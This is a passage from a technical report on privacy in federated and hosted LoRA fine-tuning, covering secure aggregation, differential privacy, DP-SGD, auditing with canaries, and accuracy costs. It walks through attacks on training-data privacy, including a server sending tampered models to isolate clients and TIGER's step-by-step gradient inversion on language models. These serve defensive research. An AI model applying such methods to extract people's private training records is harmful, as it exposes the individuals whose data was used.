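For every missing client, the server has to regenerate the masks that client shared with each remaining client. Each mask is a long list of random numbers. With 500 clients, the server must regenerate 50 × 450 = 22,500 masks if 10% are missing and 52,500 if 30% are missing. The clients needed less than two seconds. The tests did not include the extra signatures and checks against a dishonest server, which Bonawitz and colleagues expected to add only slight overhead.

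*Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a later version in which each client communicates with only some of the others. Even so, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021), rebuilding masks remained the main obstacle to larger groups. The problem matters less for companies, whose servers seldom go offline mid-round. *FederBoost* (2020), a system for large organisations, assumes nobody drops out and uses a much simpler protocol.

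### What the sum reveals

The protocol guarantees that the server learns only the sum, but the sum can reveal a lot. In a linear layer, the sum of the clients' gradients is the gradient of one large batch containing all their tokens. The span test works on this batch just as it would if a single client had sent it. DAGER, which could handle 128 short sentences on Llama 2, should do about as well if those sentences came from 16 clients with eight each. The recovered sentences wouldn't be linked to particular clients, although their content might make it obvious who wrote them. Bonawitz and colleagues promised only this degree of anonymity. In their description, the server may learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

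At normal LoRA ranks, the test almost always fails because the clients together have more tokens than it can handle. But an attacker may not need exact text. Zhu and colleagues repeated their attack on federated language models using only the combined gradients and could still learn something about what kind of data the clients had.

Two studies seem to disagree about how well summing many clients' updates hides any one client's data. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how many bits of information the sum contains about one client's data. They proved an upper limit that falls roughly in proportion to the number of clients and rises in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that their gradients behave in a regular way, which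 may not hold for deep networks. In tests with small image models, the estimated leak per round was below 5% of the information in a client's batch when more than 20 clients took part.

The batch contained 32 images, so a 5% leak is as much information as 1.6 complete images. The percentage doesn't show whether the leak is spread thinly over the whole batch or exposes one image almost completely.

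Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, looked at the worst case instead. Their server chooses the two candidate updates that are easiest to tell apart and has to decide which one a client sent, given only the sum over 60 to 90 clients. It simulates the training many times to estimate what the other clients' updates usually add up to. With a model of 210 parameters, the server's rates of false alarms and misses were both as low as 0.5%. Raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 hardly improved privacy. The server did even better with a model of 7,850 parameters.

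Larger models are harder to protect because the server can combine evidence from every parameter. The other clients' updates act as noise, which may drown out the difference between the candidates in any one parameter but not in thousands of them together. Ngo and colleagues measure how far apart the candidates are in standard deviations of this noise. In the worst case, the distance is at least

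2√(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other clients. For the earlier adapter with 131,072 parameters and 100 other clients, this gives 72. At a distance of only 5, the server already errs less than 1% of the time. Bringing the distance down to 1 would take more than half a million clients.

The formula covers any update up to a certain length, but real updates vary much less. A real server also rarely has two exact candidates to choose between. Ngo and colleagues therefore show that secure aggregation alone gives no reliable guarantee, but they don't show that a server could usually identify a client's records. They recommend adding noise. Elkordy and colleagues may well be right that the average leak is small, but a client with unusual data is closer to the worst case.

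### Comparing two sums

A server that knows the sum for all three clients (16) and the sum for the first two (14) can subtract them to find the third client's update. The protocol prevents this within a round but not between rounds.

In ordinary training the subtraction is inexact, because the model changes between rounds and the clients use different examples. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) reports that an earlier attack of this kind worked only if the server kept sending the same model and the clients kept using the same data. The attack in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) isolates only a few simple features of each client's update, which is easier than trying to recover the whole update and gave more accurate membership inference.

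### Sending different models to different clients

A malicious server has an easier way to isolate a client. The protocol hides each client's update, but the server can influence those updates through the model it sends. Pasquini and colleagues showed that the server can send the real model to one client and a "dead" model to everyone else, with weights and biases set so that the neurons never activate and every gradient is zero. If client 1 is the target, the three updates become 5, 0 and 0, so the sum is client 1's update. The attack succeeds however many clients take part, even though the masks work as designed.

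The other clients could notice that their gradients are all zero and refuse to continue. The server would then have too few participants to remove the masks. A second attack, the canary gradient, is harder to spot because it needs only two of the model's parameters. In the target's copy, these parameters get a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains a particular record. In every other client's copy, the gradient for both parameters is always zero, so the server can tell from the sum whether the target's batch contained the record. On an image classifier, this membership test was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images. It never missed a record that was present, but similar images sometimes caused false alarms.

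*LOKI* (2023) also gives clients customised models, but uses them to recover the data itself. It reconstructed 76% to 86% of all the clients' images after one round and could match each image to its client, even with hundreds of clients.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest making each mask depend on the model that the client received as well as on the shared seed, so that masks no longer cancel if two clients have different models. In the attack on client 1, clients 2 and 3 have updates of zero and send 81 and 18. With the original masks, client 1 sends 6, and the sum of 105 wraps around to 5, which is client 1's update. With the repair, client 1's masks might instead be 51 and 12, so it would send 68. The sum would then wrap around to 67, which reveals nothing about client 1's update. The repair needs no additional messages, but clients must still be able to verify each other's keys.

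The repair doesn't help if the server sends the same tampered model to everyone. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, with an added layer that keeps individual examples separate even when the update covers a large batch. The server can then recover exact copies of clients' data from the sum of their updates, though it can't tell from the sum alone which client each copy came from.

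*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) restricts the server further by revealing an entry of the sum only if at least t honest clients contributed a non-zero value to it. This blocks both attacks by Pasquini and colleagues, in which only one client's value is non-zero. However, the server also learns which entries of each client's update are zero. The rule ignores the size of the non-zero values, so a server might get around it by making the other clients' values tiny instead of zero.

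*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) makes the server commit to the list of clients' keys and collect signed evidence of who took part. This makes it harder to lie about keys or dropouts, provided the initial registration was honest. *DIST-FL* (2026) considers replacing the server entirely with cryptography impractical and favours running it inside trusted hardware instead.

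### A sum of one customer

Secure aggregation doesn't hide the customer's update in an ordinary hosted fine-tuning job, because the customer is the only participant. There is no other client to share a mask with, so the "sum" is the customer's own update. Splitting the job over several machines doesn't change this, since every part still comes from the same customer.

Customers who share processors still train separate adapters, so their updates are not added together. Adding them would hide nothing from the provider, which already has every customer's examples.

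The protocol doesn't protect the customer from outsiders either. Like an enclave, it doesn't change what the finished adapter reveals.

### Where the protocol fits

Secure aggregation is useful when several organisations train one model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a consortium of competing pharmaceutical companies that trained a model this way. The server combined their updates without gaining any information about them, and only the companies received the shared model.

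A company in the consortium could still use membership inference to learn that one of its competitors had tested a certain compound. It couldn't tell which competitor, as long as every company took part in every round. If one skipped a round, the others could compare the model's changes with and without it. The consortium relied partly on contracts to deal with the remaining risk. The protocol also made it harder to measure how much each company had contributed, which could matter to companies that want to share costs or profits fairly.

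The same arrangement could produce a shared LoRA adapter for a group of hospitals or banks, with a fine-tuning provider acting as the server. The group needs at least three members, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With three, client 1 knows only that the other two updates add up to 11, but clients 1 and 2 together can work out client 3's. The members also need hardware that can train the model, and avoiding that expense is a main reason to use a hosted service.

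Secure aggregation could also be used to pool statistics. For example, a provider whose customers train on their own machines could learn the average loss across all customers without seeing any individual customer's loss. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) uses secure aggregation this way for medical research. Each institution sends only a compact summary of its donors' cells, and the coordinator sees the total.

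The published result can still reveal who was in the data, so that study tests it separately with a membership attack. *DeSIA* (2025) presents an attack that infers private attributes of people in a dataset from only a small, fixed set of published statistics, and extends it to infer whether someone is in the dataset. Inference would be even easier if a provider published an average before and after one customer joined, because that customer's value can be calculated from the two averages and the number of customers.

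### Why averaging adapters goes wrong

Adding up updates is harder with LoRA, because the change to the model is the product BA, while clients send B and A separately. Suppose B and A are single numbers. One client has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the average change should be 1. But the two Bs average to 0, and so do the two As, so the combined adapter leaves the model unchanged.

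With matrices, multiplying the averages also multiplies each client's B by the other client's A, which gives combinations that nobody trained. For two clients with equal weight, the average of the products differs from the product of the averages by

¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

In the example, the error is ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1, which equals the entire intended change. The error grows as the clients' adapters drift apart, and *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) points out that they drift more when the clients' data differ. The error disappears if the clients have the same A or the same B.

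Several methods keep one of the two LoRA matrices identical across clients, so the server needs only a sum and secure aggregation works. *RBLA+* (2026) lists FFA-LoRA, which freezes A at a shared starting value and trains only B, and RoLoRA, which alternates between the two matrices. Alternating keeps the untrained matrix identical if all clients train only B in one round and only A in the next. If each client instead alternates within a round, the clients differ in both matrices by the end of it.

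Other methods correct the error at the server. According to *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026), FLoRA stacks the clients' adapters side by side, FedEx-LoRA adds the missing part to the frozen base weights, and FlexLoRA rebuilds the full updates, averages them and compresses the result into new adapters. In their usual form, these methods need each client's B and A, which secure aggregation hides.

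| Method | Is the average exact? | Is a sum of small matrices enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging B and A separately | No | Yes |
| FFA-LoRA (A frozen) | Yes | Yes |
| RoLoRA (B and A in turn) | Yes | Yes |
| FLoRA (stacking) | Yes | No |
| FedEx-LoRA (correcting the base weights) | Yes | No |
| FlexLoRA (rebuilding and compressing) | Only before compression | No |

Clients could avoid this conflict by multiplying B and A themselves and sending the masked product, which the server can add up correctly. But *CF-LoRA* (2026) notes that this gives up LoRA's compact form. For the earlier 4096-by-4096 matrix at rank 16, each client would send 128 times as many numbers.

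The server-side methods have drawbacks even without encryption. Stacking makes the shared adapter larger with every client, and *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) criticises its heavy traffic. *SeFoRA* (2026) criticises FedEx-LoRA for needing more computation as well as more communication. FedEx-LoRA also changes the base model, so the group couldn't publish the result as a small adapter for the original model.

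### Encrypted LoRA in practice

If the clients send only the adapter matrices B and A, encryption adds little time. Bossy and colleagues used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers that it can't read. The clients hold the key jointly, so they can decrypt the total only by working together. Aggregating an adapter of 24.8 million parameters took 11.33 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to size, a full model with 7 billion parameters would take almost an hour per round.

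The encryption caused no loss of accuracy compared with the same averaging done unencrypted, because it was precise enough for the adapter's 16-bit numbers. Both versions averaged the adapter's B and A matrices separately, so the comparison doesn't measure the error this introduces.

*Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) shows how to apply pairwise masks when clients with weaker hardware train only part of the adapter. Each client masks only the columns of B that it trains and the matching part of A. Two clients can share a mask only on columns that both of them train. If only one client trains a column in some round, the sum for that column is that client's unmasked update, which the server can read even though the system has many clients. A rule like the one in *Per-element Secure Aggregation* would withhold such a column, but the client's work on it would be lost.

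*SHE-LoRA* (2025) reduces the overhead of homomorphic encryption by encrypting only selected columns. In tests on OpenLLaMA-3B and BERT-Large, it cut both encryption time and traffic by at least 98% compared with two alternatives, one of which, MaskCrypt, also encrypts only some of the parameters. But the server still receives each client's unencrypted columns separately, so the protection depends on encrypting the columns that would reveal the most.

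## How much protection do clipping and noise give?

Secure aggregation hides who sent which update, but the sum of the updates and the finished adapter still depend on every record. Clipping and noise weaken that dependence. Combined in the right proportion, they provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one record from the result. Neither provides this limit alone. Many published tests of defences use noise far too weak to give a meaningful limit.

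### The definition

Differential privacy compares training on two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ

E can be any result an attacker might look for, such as "the adapter completes this patient's name with the right diagnosis". Adding or removing the patient's letter can raise the probability of E to at most e^ε times what it was, plus a small allowance δ, often 0.00001. These probabilities come from random choices during training, so a procedure without randomness can't satisfy differential privacy unless it produces the same output whatever the data.

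The exponent makes epsilon easy to misread. This table leaves out δ and shows the limits for an attacker who starts out 1% sure that a record was in the data:

| Epsilon | Factor e^ε | Attacker's belief afterwards, at most | Members caught at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 30% |
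| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 100% |

These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. Most real attackers fall well short of them, as they did in the membership tests on LoRA adapters at an epsilon of 10. But the attack with a tampered base model came close to the limit.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD is the standard way to train a model with this guarantee. One step goes like this:

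1. Draw a batch by including each example independently with the same small probability. Suppose this selects two examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately. Say they are (3, 4) and (0, 0.5).
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, here 1. The first has length 5, so divide it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8). The second is short enough already.
4. Add them up, which gives (0.6, 1.3).
5. Add random noise to each entry, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation zC. The number z is the noise multiplier. With z = 1, the noise might be (−0.9, 0.4), and the sum becomes (−0.3, 1.7).
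6. Divide by the batch size and pass the result to an ordinary optimiser such as Adam.

Clipping ensures that no example can move the sum by more than C, so the trainer knows how much noise will hide any one example's contribution. The noise added to the sum doesn't grow with the batch size, so in a batch of 1,000 examples it changes each entry of the average by only about 0.001.

Epsilon accumulates because every step uses the same data. The simplest rule adds up the epsilons, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 each give 10. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) states a better rule for k steps,

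ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + 2kε²

which gives 1.7 for the same 1,000 steps, at the price of adding δ′ (here 0.00001) to the total δ. The privacy losses at different steps partly cancel, so the total grows more slowly than the number of steps.

For bell-curve noise, one can calculate epsilon directly from the noise multiplier. If an example takes part in k steps,

ρ = k / (2z²) and ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

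With z = 1 and δ = 0.00001, epsilon is 5.3 after one step and 98 after 100 steps. Raising z to 10 lowers the 100-step epsilon to 5.3. In practice, each step uses a random sample of the data, so most steps don't include a given example. Calculations that account for this sampling give much lower values.

### Clipping without noise

Without step 5, the sum in the example is (0.6, 1.3) if the first record is in the batch and (0, 0.5) if it isn't. If E is the result (0.6, 1.3), its probability is 1 with the record and 0 without it, so no finite ε satisfies 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ unless δ is 1. Choosing the batches at random hardly helps, since almost every record ends up in a batch eventually.

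Clipping multiplies each example's gradient by a single positive number, which leaves its direction unchanged. The rows of the batch's gradient therefore normally span the same inputs as before, so the span test should still work. Adam's rescaling also undoes part of the shrinking caused by clipping.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured what clipping does in practice. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a training set of 75,000 other examples, repeated each between 1 and 50 times, and trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for four small models. They then gave each model the text before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in its answer. These are the shares they recovered:

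| Model | Copies of each secret | No protection | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% |

Clipping reduced leakage in two of the models at moderate repetition. But at 50 copies the clipped Llama model leaked every secret, and clipping made the leak worse for Gemma 3. Clipping limits how much one example contributes per step, so it does little to protect a secret that appears 50 times in every pass over the data.

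### Noise without clipping

Noise without a clipping bound also fails to give differential privacy, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible record. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a record with a gradient of length 1 is fairly well hidden, but one with a gradient of length 1,000 moves the sum of gradients by 1,000 standard deviations. However much noise the trainer adds, a record with a larger gradient could exist, so epsilon has no finite value unless something else bounds the gradients.

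Such noise may still stop a particular attack. DAGER, for example, fails because even a little noise makes the correct tokens fail its span test. Kalikman and colleagues showed with TIGER that this failure was due more to DAGER's design than to the protection the noise gives.

In the earlier example, the true inputs lay on the plane a + 2b = 2c. Suppose noise tilts the plane to a + 2b = 2.1c. The true input (2, 0, 1) now fails the exact test. But it is 0.03 from the tilted plane, while the wrong input (1, 0, 0) is 0.33 away, so an attacker who measures distances can still tell them apart.

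For models that read from left to right, TIGER works like this:

1. For each of the first 15 layers, compute the subspace spanned by the gradient. Keep only as many of the strongest directions as the batch has tokens. The attack assumes that the observer knows how many texts there are and how long each one is.
2. For the next unknown token, start from a random vector typical of real text at that position. Run it through the layers, together with the vectors already recovered for that text.
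3. At each layer, scale the resulting vector to length 1 and measure its distance from the subspace. Adjust the starting vector for 3,000 steps to reduce the sum of the squared distances.
4. Repeat this from 500 random starting points and keep the best result.
5. Once every position has a vector, replace each with the most similar vector in the vocabulary.

When TIGER searches for the opening token of another text, it also penalises directions that earlier opening tokens already explain. Without this penalty, it tends to find the same text several times. Removing the penalty lowered the ROUGE-1 score for batches of four from 54.9 to 32.0.

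Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack on full gradients from Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, with Wikipedia passages cut to 16 tokens. They added noise of a given standard deviation to every entry of the gradient. TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Passages in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
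| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 54.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero with noise at every level tested. Storing the gradients as 16-bit numbers, which is not a privacy defence, also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but it reduced TIGER's score for four passages only from 99.1 to 94.5.

The headline result, a score above 70 at a noise level of 0.001, holds only for a single passage. Adding passages lowered the attack's score more than lengthening a passage did. At a noise level of 0.00005, TIGER scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens but 39.7 on eight passages of 16 tokens each. The lowest scores in the table may mean very little, because LAMP, on a different model, scored around 20 on batches of 8 and 16 passages with or without noise, perhaps mostly by guessing common words.

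That other model was EmbeddingGemma, an encoder like BERT, so TIGER has to adjust all the tokens at once. To stop several guesses from collapsing into one, it adds a second objective, which requires the guesses together to account for all of the gradient's directions. This version is much more sensitive to noise. Noise of 0.00001 cut its score on a single passage from 90.8 to 48.1.

### What TIGER's noise is worth

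Kalikman and colleagues describe their noise as "DP-style", but they report neither clipping nor an epsilon, which can't be calculated without clipping. Suppose the client had also clipped each passage's gradient to a length of 1. Noise of 0.001 would then be a multiplier of 0.001, so ρ would be 500,000 and epsilon about 505,000 for a single step. If averaging over eight passages reduced each one's influence to an eighth, epsilon would be about 8,400, which is still too large for any protection.

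To get an epsilon of 5.3 for one step with this noise, the client would have to clip each gradient to a length of 0.001. TIGER would then almost certainly fail, because it relies on the gradient being concentrated in a few strong directions while the noise is spread thinly over thousands. In a 4096-by-4096 matrix, noise with standard deviation σ has a strength of about 128σ in its strongest direction, or 0.13 when σ is 0.001. Gradient directions well above 0.13 stand out from the noise, but a gradient clipped to 0.001 has no direction stronger than 0.001, and the noise is more than a hundred times stronger than that.

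TIGER is therefore evidence that small amounts of noise give little protection, but it is not evidence against differential privacy. The tests of UTR, which limited gradients to a length of 1, are consistent with this. Noise of 0.01, which hardly hindered the attack, corresponds to an epsilon of about 5,500 per step, and noise of 2, which stopped it, corresponds to about 2.5.

Kalikman and colleagues found that noise hardly affected Gemma's accuracy on a question-answering task until it exceeded 0.01, but they attacked only gradients with noise up to 0.001. A client could apparently have added ten times as much noise with little loss of accuracy, and it is unknown how well TIGER would work at that level.

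### Does LoRA add its own noise?

LoRA training starts from a random matrix A, and LoRA models leak less than fully fine-tuned ones in several tests. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024), in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, argue that this randomness acts as privacy noise. They study a version of LoRA that freezes A and trains only B. With plain gradient descent, one step then changes the model's weights by −ηGAᵀA instead of −ηG, and one can write

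GAᵀA = G + G(AᵀA − I)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves G unchanged. If A's entries have a variance of 1/r, AᵀA equals I on average, so the last term looks like noise centred on zero. It gets larger as the rank r gets smaller. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi prove a formal guarantee on this basis, with no added noise.

The resemblance to DP-SGD is misleading, because this "noise" is a multiple of the gradient. Take a rank-1 adapter with A = (a, b), so that AᵀA has the rows (a², ab) and (ab, b²). Suppose the gradient G has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) if a certain record is in the data, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) if it isn't. The update is proportional to one of these tables:

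With the record: (a², ab), (ab, b²)

Without it: (a², ab), (a² + ab, ab + b²)

The top right and bottom left entries are equal with the record and differ by a² without it. An attacker who knows the two possible gradients can tell the cases apart by comparing these entries, without knowing A. The comparison fails only if a is exactly zero, which has probability zero because a is drawn from a bell curve. The probability that the entries are equal is therefore 1 with the record and 0 without it, as with clipping alone, so no finite epsilon satisfies the definition.

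Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, prove this in general. A random projection can be private when it acts on a single row, but not when it acts on a whole matrix. The first step of ordinary LoRA has the same form as the matrix projection, so it isn't private either. They also ran a membership attack on LoRA image classifiers in which the attacker knew every record but one and chose that record to be easy to spot. The AUC was at least 0.996 at every rank from 16 to 512.

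The conflict with the earlier proof seems to come from the proof's last step. The proof treats GAᵀ, which determines B, as a random summary of the gradients. But the released weights contain B multiplied by the same A, which reveals part of the randomness that was supposed to hide the data. Publishing the adapter file reveals A itself.

The proof's conditions would exclude ordinary training anyway. It requires the quantity

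Γ = ηβbλ / (4C²T((1 + ηβ)^T − 1))

to exceed 1. Here b is the batch size, T the number of steps, C the maximum length of an example's gradient, β a limit on how fast gradients change, and λ the squared strength of the weakest direction in the summed gradients. For a weight matrix with n rows, λ can't exceed T²C²/n, and (1 + ηβ)^T − 1 is at least Tηβ. It follows that Γ is at most b/(4n). In the GPT-2 model that Malekmohammadi and Farnadi tested, n is 768, so the batch would need more than 3,072 examples. They used batches of 8 and 16.

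Their experiments show that LoRA can weaken a realistic attack. On the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages, the AUC of a membership test fell from 0.876 with full fine-tuning to 0.757 with LoRA and 0.614 with LoRA's A matrix frozen. On Penn Treebank, a collection that includes news text, it barely fell, from 0.963 to 0.961 and 0.952. The protection varies too much between datasets for a customer to count on it.

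*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more cautious version of the idea, conjecturing that LoRA reduces each record's influence by forcing updates into a few directions. That may be true, but reducing influence without adding noise gives no privacy guarantee, as with clipping alone.

Low rank may add to the protection that noise gives. Hu and colleagues show that a random projection can lower epsilon further, because a random rank-16 subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space captures on average only 0.4% of the squared length of any one record's effect. Their proof assumes that the noise is added before the projection, but the usual private version of LoRA adds it afterwards, so the benefit doesn't necessarily carry over.

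### One example, one person or one customer

An epsilon can only be interpreted together with its privacy unit, which is what the two datasets in the definition differ by. In ordinary DP-SGD, the unit is one training example. If a patient has ten letters in the data and epsilon is 1 per letter, the patient's epsilon is 10, because removing the patient means removing all ten letters. The factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 22,026, and δ grows too. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) criticises example-level protection because the people who contribute most get the weakest protection.

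Repetition matters just as much in real attacks. In one test without protection, Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma 2's training data at different frequencies. The attack recovered none of those that appeared once, 36% of those that appeared five times and 90% of those that appeared ten times.

The trainer can fix this by adding up everything one person contributes to a step and clipping the total. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) did this for language models, because someone may type a sensitive phrase several times and it should still be protected. Suppose a patient has three letters in the batch, each with the gradient (3, 4), and the clipping length is 1. Clipping each letter separately leaves a total of (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3. Clipping the patient's total leaves (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so noise scaled to that length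 covers all three letters.

The trainer needs to know which records belong to whom, and even then the guarantee doesn't cover everything about a person. If a patient's diagnosis also appears in a relative's letters, removing the patient's own records leaves the diagnosis in the data. A company's pricing rule that shapes every record is even less protected, because removing any one person's records wouldn't change what the model learns about the rule.

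Using the customer's whole dataset as the unit would cover the pricing rule, but the adapter could then learn almost nothing from the customer, because it would have to be nearly as likely to result from training on no data at all. This unit makes sense only when many customers train one model together and each contributes a small part of the data.

### What the guarantee covers

A differential privacy guarantee still holds after any further computation that doesn't use the private data again. *cpSGD* (2018) uses this property to conclude that protecting the averaged gradients also protects the trained model. If an adapter has an epsilon of 3, the same bound applies to the merged checkpoint, the endpoint's answers and any text the model generates, however many queries an attacker makes. Adam computes its running averages from the noisy gradients, so the guarantee also covers a saved training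 checkpoint that includes them.

The guarantee doesn't cover anything else computed from the raw records. A hosting provider can still read the training file. The log-probabilities and training losses it returns to the customer are computed from the exact text, without noise, so a customer who sends them to an outside tracking service leaks information that epsilon doesn't cover. The customer also has to trust that the provider added the noise, since the customer can't check this from a single adapter.

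### Audits with planted records

An audit can catch a missing or faulty guarantee. The auditor writes made-up records called canaries, plants a random half of them in the training data, and tests whether an attack can tell the two halves apart. The definition limits how well any attack can do, so a successful one gives a minimum for epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((share of planted canaries caught − δ) / false alarm rate)

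For example, Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's membership test on Penn Treebank detected 55.6% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%, even with A frozen. As a rough audit, this result implies that epsilon was at least ln(55.6), or about 4, so a provider's claim that epsilon was 1 for that model would have been false.

An audit can't establish a maximum epsilon, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The number of canaries also limits what an audit can prove. With 3,000 unplanted canaries and no false alarms, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.1%. Even a perfect attack then proves only that epsilon is at least about 7, so the audit can't distinguish an epsilon of 7 from one of 7,000. Audits also lose power when the noise is strong. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that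 its improved canaries gave less consistent gains at an epsilon of 1, probably because so little of the signal was left.

An auditor who uses the wrong canaries can easily mistake a leaky model for a safe one. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on the Enron emails. They made canaries by having the base model write office emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. These emails were odd enough to stand out but close enough to real language for a LoRA adapter to memorise. Strings of random tokens, an older kind of canary, usually gave a weaker signal. The higher the adapter's rank, the odder the most effective canaries were.

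Mitchell and colleagues tested a model trained with clipping and very weak noise, at a noise multiplier of 1/256, which gives no useful guarantee. They express the guarantee as μ, the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves that an attacker would have to tell apart. By their more realistic estimate, the guarantee allowed a μ of about 572. An attack is already worrying at 1.35, where it can catch 75% of members at a false alarm rate of 25%. Only the canary emails written by the model revealed a leak above 1.35, so the model would have passed a test that used any older kind of canary.

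In the same test, even this tiny amount of noise lowered the measured leak considerably compared with clipping alone at an equal number of training steps. But its guarantee was worthless, so it gave no assurance against a stronger attack.

Mitchell and colleagues also audited generated text. They used a model trained without noise to generate 100,000 emails, then trained a second model on those emails. Membership inference on the second model still detected the original canaries, although less well than on the first. A company that releases only generated text therefore still leaks information about its training data, unless it trained the generator with differential privacy.

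With an epsilon of 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts across four models, each trained three times (the zeros in the table). They also recovered none when they sampled ten answers per secret. But the formal guarantee was set for a single training example. For a secret with 50 copies, epsilon rises to 250, a limit too weak to guarantee any meaningful protection, so the only evidence of protection at 50 copies is the 960 attempts that failed. If these were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The private models had also learned their tasks less well, which may explain part of the result.

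Noor and colleagues found that membership scores poorly predict which secrets an attacker can extract. Among planted secrets in the models without noise, the best score distinguished extracted secrets from the rest with an AUC of only 0.69. An auditor worried about phone numbers appearing in answers therefore has to try to extract them.

### Noise shared among clients

In federated learning, the simple options are to have the server add the noise or to have each client add its own, and both have drawbacks. If the server adds it after receiving the updates, the clients have no protection from the server. If each of 100 clients adds enough noise to protect itself, say with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the sum of their updates has a standard deviation of 100, ten times what is needed to protect the shared model.

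Secure aggregation lets the clients split the noise between them. Each of the 100 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the sum has the intended standard deviation of √100, or 10. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which uses this approach for statistics, notes that each client's share of the noise is too small to protect that client on its own. The masks are therefore essential, because without them the server would see each update with almost no noise.

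Secure aggregation works with whole numbers that wrap around, but bell-curve noise has decimals. *cpSGD* instead uses binomial noise, which is like the number of heads in many coin tosses. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) uses a whole-number version of the bell curve, and proves that sums of this noise follow the same curve extremely closely, though not exactly, at the settings that matter.

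When clients drop out, the total contains less noise. If 30 of the 100 leave, the standard deviation of the total noise falls from 10 to √70, or about 8.4. Dishonest clients have the same effect, since they can tell the server what noise they added and let it subtract their shares. To be safe against both, the group has to decide in advance how many members might leave or cheat, and have every client add more noise. To get a standard deviation of 10 from only 50 honest clients, each must add noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1, and the sum will be noisier than necessary if all 100 stay and are honest. A single hosted customer has nobody to share the noise with, so whoever runs the training has to add all of it.

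## What do clipping and noise cost in accuracy and compute?

Differentially private training takes longer and usually produces a less accurate model. On some tasks accuracy falls by about one percentage point, while on others the loss cancels the entire gain from fine-tuning. The size of the loss depends mainly on how much the model has to learn from the private records and how many records contain each thing it has to learn.

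### Where the loss comes from

Clipping biases training. Suppose three examples have gradients of 1, 1 and −5 for a single parameter. They add up to −3, so ordinary training raises the parameter. Clipping to a length of 1 turns the −5 into −1, so the sum becomes 1 and training lowers the parameter instead. A larger batch with the same mix of examples would still move the parameter in the wrong direction.

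The noise added at each step can be larger than the summed gradients, though it averages out over many steps. If training changes p parameters, the noise has a length of about zC√p, where z is the noise multiplier and C the clipping length. With both set to 1, that is about 89,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 6,300 for an adapter with 40 million. The clipped gradients of 4,096 examples add up to a length of at most 4,096, so the noise would be at least about 22 times as long as that sum in the full model and 1.5 times as long in the adapter.

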